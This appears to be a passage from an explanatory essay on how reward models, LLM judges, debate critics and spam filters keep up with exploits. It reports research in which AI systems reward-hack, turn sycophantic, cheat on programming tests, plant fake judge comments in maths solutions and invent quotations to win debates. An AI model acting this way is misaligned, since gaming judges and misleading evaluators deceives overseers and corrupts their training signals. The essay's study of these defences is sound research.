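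Some evidence suggests that shared guidelines help. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that when raters were told to judge the substance of an answer, only 5.9% of their written reasons mentioned style, and 1.4% mentioned features such as agreement with the user. The researchers take this as a sign that the guidance worked. But raters who know they shouldn't reward style have a good reason not to mention it, and they may not notice its influence. A better test would be to show raters the same answer with and without bold headings and see whether their choices change.

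Sensible guidelines can also create new targets. Wang and colleagues asked raters to consider whether code had enough comments explaining what it did, and a search could learn to add reassuring comments to code that doesn't work. But for science and programming, they recruited raters with relevant degrees or work experience, who should be harder to fool this way. They note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring such specialists in 2025.

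Expert judgements seem to produce more stable rankings. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change* (2025) tested how easily removing a few votes changes a chatbot ranking. A ranking based on expert raters and carefully written questions held up better than Chatbot Arena's. But a stable ranking can still be wrong, because experts who all fell for the same tactic would also produce one.

Expertise and time help less when a question has no clear answer. Zhao and colleagues asked four committed computer science students to compare answers to questions such as how to improve the education system. The students had guidelines, unlimited time and the chance to ask for clarification, but still agreed very little. If one student had objected to an answer the others liked, a reviewer would have struggled to tell whether that student had spotted an exploit or had different taste.

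## Do machine judges and filters keep pace?

Even if every rater learned to spot invented studies, the main model would keep inventing them until the developer retrained the reward model on the new votes. Message filters have the same weakness, because senders can change what they write while the filter stays the same. Whether these judges and filters keep pace therefore depends on how often people update them and how people find out which answers or messages are bad.

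### Retraining the reward model on new votes

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found that their reward models were least reliable for the highest-scoring answers, probably because the training data contained few answers that good. As an early remedy, they trained the best model they could and asked crowdworkers to compare its answers. They added these comparisons to the earlier ones, then trained a new reward model and a new main model. They repeated this about once a week.

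To test whether the new votes helped, the researchers trained two reward models on equal amounts of data. The first learned from about 44,000 comparisons between ordinary answers. For the second, two-thirds of the comparisons involved better answers, including some from models that had already been through the process. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the main model trained with the second reward model. But crowdworkers had also supplied the votes, so an exploit that fooled them would have looked like an improvement.

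New votes also became harder to learn from. The final reward model correctly predicted crowdworkers' votes 74% of the time for ordinary answers, but only 67% for answers from the retrained models. Guessing would have been right half the time, so the model's advantage over guessing fell from 24 percentage points to 17.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four rounds of retraining, using a large reward model in place of human raters. With each round, the small reward models matched the large one's preferences more closely, which left the main model less to exploit. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some exploitation remained after the fourth. Keeping the large model's votes from every earlier round worked much better than using only the latest ones. However, the large model was perfectly consistent and its preferences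 were correct by definition, so the experiment couldn't include exploits that fool the raters themselves.

Newer methods update the judge much more often than once a week. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes one that recalibrates a scoring model at every training step, using the human-labelled part of its data. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), the reward model also receives the main model's internal states, which helps it adjust as the main model changes. Both methods can adapt to a change in the answers long before people have judged whether the change is good. Removing people altogether seems to work badly, though. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), models that generate their own rewards often fail to develop a reliable judge without human preference data.

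### Attacking the reward model first

Developers can also search for a reward model's weaknesses before the main model finds them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to do this with a method called Adv-RM. The attacker writes answers that the target reward model must rate above average. Each such answer earns

*R*<sub>1</sub> − *λR*<sub>2</sub>

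Here *R*<sub>1</sub> is the target's score, *R*<sub>2</sub> is a second reward model's score, and *λ* is a weight, usually greater than 1. Suppose *λ* is 10. An answer that gets 1 from the target and −2 from the second model gives the attacker a reward of 21, while an answer that gets 1 from both gives it −9. The attacker therefore learns to write answers that the target scores high and the second model scores low.

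The attacker found that one leading reward model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the question, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and a third to text without punctuation. In 79 to 100% of cases, depending on the reward model, human judges agreed that the attacker's answer was worse than the ordinary answer it was paired with.

Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of these answers to the reward model's training data, each marked as worse than an ordinary answer, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attacks stopped working. A language model trained by ordinary RLHF with the retrained reward model stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as one trained with a conventional reward model. The process needed about three times as much computing as standard RLHF but no new human votes.

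Anyone can see that these gibberish exploits are bad, whereas the worry about human adaptation concerns exploits that people miss. Adv-RM finds answers on which two reward models disagree. If both models learned from raters who like invented studies, both will score an invented study highly, so the attacker will get no reward for writing one.

A later method detects some of the errors that reward models share. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained two models against each other. The "hacker" searches for answers that score highly without being good. The "auditor" tries to detect those answers from the reward model's internal activity, which contains more information than the final score. The software updates the auditor whenever the hacker starts to escape detection.

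During ordinary RLHF, the auditor then estimates the probability *A* that an answer is genuine, and the software multiplies the reward by *A<sup>γ</sup>*, where *γ* sets how severe the penalty is. On average, the auditor gave genuine answers a probability of 0.89 and exploits 0.21, although the reward model scored both about equally. With *γ* set to 2, an answer at 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward and one at 0.21 keeps 4%.

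The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model:

| | Before RLHF | Ordinary RLHF | Adv-RM | With the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, such as dropping a correct answer when the user disagrees | 34% | 68% | 48% | 36% |
| Cheating on programming tests | 4% | 57% | 36% | 18% |
| Length of summaries, in tokens (word fragments) | 142 | 341 | 198 | 157 |

The model stayed almost as helpful as after ordinary RLHF. The auditor wrongly flagged 4 to 7% of genuine answers and missed 5 to 9% of exploits.

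The experiment also gives a rough measure of how well a machine's training on one exploit carries over to another. An auditor trained only on sycophancy shortened the summaries 91% as much as one trained on length, but it reduced cheating on programming tests only 31% as much as one trained on cheating. Across all six such combinations, the share ranged from 23 to 91%. The hospital phishing trial implied a carry-over of about 3% per round for people, though most employees saw at most a page or two of advice, while the auditor trained on a steady supply of examples.

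When a model was rewarded only for cheating on programming tests, its sycophancy also rose from 36% to 59%. So a search that finds one weakness may teach the model a more general habit of looking for weaknesses.

Beigi and colleagues tested only exploits that researchers already knew how to measure. Their examples of genuine answers came from human preferences, which they checked against a separate measure for each task. No such measure would exist for a weakness that nobody has noticed. They also stopped updating the auditor before the final training, and a longer search might eventually get past it.

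### Letting a critic help the judge

Developers increasingly use language models as judges because they can follow written instructions and assess work that would take a person hours to read. But *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that even leading commercial models can approve answers that contain no real reasoning.

Google DeepMind tested whether a second AI could help. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style maths problems, using a weaker, unchanging Gemini model as the judge. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

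With the judge alone, the solver soon learned reward hacking, raising its score without doing the task better. Its rewards kept climbing, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. It mainly did this by including comments in its solutions that seemed to come from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Meanwhile, the judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

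In the debate version, a critic reads each solution and argues that it is wrong before the judge decides. The solver and the critic are the same model with different instructions, and training improves it in both roles. The judge votes eight times. If six votes go to the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25.

The solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy took longer to peak with debate, but then stayed close to that level instead of falling. This stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer who doesn't know the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

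The critic seems to have helped because it learned alongside the solver. In preliminary experiments, fixed critics gave no better results than the judge alone. This is some of the best evidence that a defence can keep pace with an automated search if both learn in the same training run, even when the final judge stays fixed.

But the critic found exploits too. In preliminary experiments without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. A limit of 150 words or less fixed this but made subtle errors harder to explain. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made up for some of the judge's weakness. In a separate test, a critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth improved only slowly, although the same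 model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

Christiano had argued that a defender as skilled as the attacker could recognise manipulation. Here the critic was as skilled as the solver, but it still had to persuade a weaker judge, and persuading that judge was sometimes easier than proving a claim.

In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton would have people write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules when something went wrong, rather than judge answers. They expect strong optimization against any fixed judge to find flaws, however intelligent the judge is, so the auditing and revising would probably never end.

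The word limit is an example of such a revision. Maths problems have known answers, so the researchers could see that accuracy collapsed without the limit. In debates about how to improve the education system, they would still notice a critic that won nearly every time, but would struggle to tell whether it was exposing bad answers or fooling the judge. An auditor with an afternoon to study one debate has a great advantage over a rater with four minutes, and the critic's objections would show where to look. But the auditor could still fall for an argument that fooled everyone else.

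### From blocked words to learned spam filters

Email providers have defended people against persistent senders for much longer than AI developers have. Early spam filters relied on hand-written rules, such as blocking any message that contained "free money". A spammer could get around this rule in seconds by writing "fr3e m0ney", and somebody then had to write a new rule.

In 2002 Graham, who later wrote the essay on addictiveness, helped popularise spam filters that learn. The software counts how often each word appears in a user's spam and in their other mail. If "mortgage" appears in 5% of spam and 0.1% of other mail, a message containing it has 50 times higher odds of being spam than it would before checking for the word. If half of all mail is spam, that means about a 98% chance. The filter combines many such clues, and learns new ones whenever the user marks a message as spam. A misspelling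 like "m0ney" soon becomes a better clue than "money", because honest senders hardly ever use it.

Large providers can learn from all their users' reports at once. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*, from December 2024, describes a language model that the company trained on spam, phishing and harmful software. Google says the model blocked 20% more spam than before and reviewed 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day. Users reported 35% fewer scams in their inboxes during the first month of the holiday season than a year earlier. The drop could mean that fewer scams got through, or that those that did were harder to recognise.

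Filters need to update quickly because attackers constantly change their material. Google says that 63% of the harmful documents Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next, so a filter that recognised only yesterday's documents would miss most of today's. Filters can also gain time by holding messages back. ITPro's *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning* describes a model that delays fewer than one message in 2,000 for closer inspection. Readers could also take time to inspect a message, but attackers set false deadlines to prevent this.

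Gmail blocks more than 100 million phishing attempts a day, according to *Gmail bloquea 100 millones de intentos de phishing diarios* (Ramírez, 2026), which includes an interview with the head of Google's Trust & Safety team. Google states in *Email that keeps your private information safe* that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and harmful software. If Gmail blocked exactly 99.9% of phishing attempts, about 100,000 would still reach people every day. If people clicked on these as often as the hospital's untrained employees clicked on the test emails, scammers would get about 14,000 clicks a day.

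Another weakness of the 99.9% figure is that Google can count a missed scam only if somebody later discovers it. An exploit that nobody ever recognised would not lower the figure, however much data Google collected.

Attackers now use the same technology as the filters. Claims Journal's *Scammers Used Gemini AI to Help Build Spam Messages, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google sued a suspected Chinese cybercrime group in June 2026, alleging that the group had used Google's Gemini to help build spam messages. Google also uses Gemini to screen advertisements. According to heise online's *Google blocked over 8 billion ads with AI assistance in 2025*, the company says its newer models recognise what an advertiser intends, whereas older systems looked for keywords. It also says it blocks over 99% of ads that break its rules before anyone sees them.

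Since 2025 Google has also offered scam warnings on some Android phones. Software on the phone checks calls and texts for signs of a scam, such as a supposed bank employee asking for an urgent transfer, and warns the user during the conversation. Analysing conversations on the phone itself protects people's privacy, but it also means Google learns of a missed scam only if someone reports it.

### Wanted messages that never arrive

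Filters that block more bad messages usually block more good ones too. Senders are more likely to notice this than recipients, who may never find out. The New York Post's Barrabi (2026), in *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year*, reports that a consulting firm told Google on June 30, 2025 that Gmail was marking Republican fundraising emails as spam. On September 15, Google stopped using the blacklist responsible. In those eleven weeks, first-time donations through the Republican platform WinRed were 75% below normal across three email providers.

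The $117 million estimate is uncertain and comes from a partisan dispute, and it also covers an earlier problem with Microsoft's Outlook. Comparing donations with normal levels can't rule out other causes. But the delay still matters, because these senders had consultants, detailed records and a strong reason to complain. Someone whose job application went to a spam folder would probably assume the employer wasn't interested.

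False alarms may have become more common. Alaa reports in *Gmail Inbox Placement Fell 9.4 Points in 2026, Validity Says* that the share of emails reaching Gmail inboxes fell from 91.0% to 81.6% between the first and third quarters of 2026. The figures come from Validity, a company that helps businesses get their marketing emails delivered, and they don't show how many of the missing emails recipients wanted.

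Horne (2026) reports in *Gmail is making it a little harder for you to ignore political* that in September 2026 Google began exempting verified candidates, parties and political committees from Gmail's usual spam filtering, as long as they keep their spam rate below 0.3%. A committee that emails a million people could receive almost 3,000 complaints and keep its exemption. The limit discourages senders from annoying people, but an email that misled every reader without their noticing would pass as easily as an honest one. Recipients had no say in the change, although the filter is supposed to serve them.

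### Four detectors and no agreed definition

Spam filters have a reasonably clear target, since most people know which messages they don't want. Clickbait is harder to define. In *Does Clickbait Actually Attract More Clicks?*, Molina, Sundar and colleagues (2021) ran four clickbait detectors on the same real headlines, and the detectors agreed on only 47%.

Each detector could still have been fairly accurate. Four detectors that were each right 83% of the time, and made their mistakes independently, would all agree on about 47% of headlines (0.83<sup>4</sup> + 0.17<sup>4</sup>). But Molina and colleagues give a good reason to think the detectors were measuring different things. Some developers had asked people to label individual headlines. Others had assumed that every headline from certain websites was clickbait and that reputable newspapers never used it. A detector trained the second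 way may learn to recognise a website's usual topics instead of clickbait techniques, and it would miss the curiosity-gap headlines that reputable newspapers also publish.

In two experiments with readers, Molina and colleagues also found that clickbait headlines aroused no more curiosity than other headlines. Both the detectors and the researchers had defined clickbait by features of its style, such as questions, lists and words like "this". Publishers can escape such detectors by changing their style, as many may have done with Facebook's phrase detector.

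### How far machines depend on people's complaints

Each of these defences depends on somebody or something to supply the correct labels:

| | Updates | Source of labels | Known errors | Controlled by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reward model | About weekly at Anthropic in 2022 | Crowdworkers' new votes | Wrong about 26–33% of votes | AI developer |
| Auditor | While training against the hacker, then fixed | Old human preferences and a measure for each task | Flags 4–7% of genuine answers | AI developer |
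| Debate | Critic throughout training, judge never | The judge's verdicts, under rules that people write | Critic attacks some correct solutions | AI developer |
| Gmail | Reviews users' reports daily | Users' reports and known attacks | Blocked some political emails for eleven weeks | Google |
| Clickbait detectors | Whenever someone retrains them | Human labels or the website's reputation | Disagree on 53% of headlines | Whoever runs them |

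AI developers have an advantage that Google lacks against spammers, because they run the exploit search as well as the defence. They can read any answer, stop the training or go back to an earlier version. But they choose which exploits to look for, and have less reason to look for ones that make a product more popular.

Defences that learn from complaints must wait for someone to notice harm, but they don't have to wait for the average person to notice. Suppose a scam fools a million people, and half of them take more than a year to realise it. If those still fooled realise at a steady rate, about 1,900 people will do so on the first day. Even if only one in a hundred of them reports it, the filter will have 19 reports within a day. It could then protect nearly everyone who hasn't yet received the message, while 99.8% of the first victims still believe it.

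This works only if many people receive similar messages. If the scammer sends that message to 1,000 people, the filter will get about ten reports, spread over years. An AI that writes a different message for each person could keep every version from getting as many reports as a filter needs. The filter would then have to recognise what the messages have in common, as the auditor did when it learned about sycophancy and also reduced length.

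Having many victims doesn't help a filter while none of them can notice the harm. If a pension fund's customers can discover its high fees only from their first annual statement, the filter will receive no complaints about the fees in the first eleven months, even if the fund has a million customers. It would need another source of labels, such as an expert who compared the fees on the day the fund opened. Complaints can also be wrong. People may report a message because they dislike the sender or don't want to hear something true.

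Some labels don't require anyone to recognise an exploit. Facebook's readers marked a story as disappointing just by coming straight back from it, and checking a maths solution against an answer key can reveal a mistake within seconds. A machine can use such signals to learn about a tactic before any person understands it. These signals are easiest to find where mistakes have quick, measurable consequences. They are hardest to find for beliefs about politics or morality, where the only evidence available may be opinions that the exploit has already changed.
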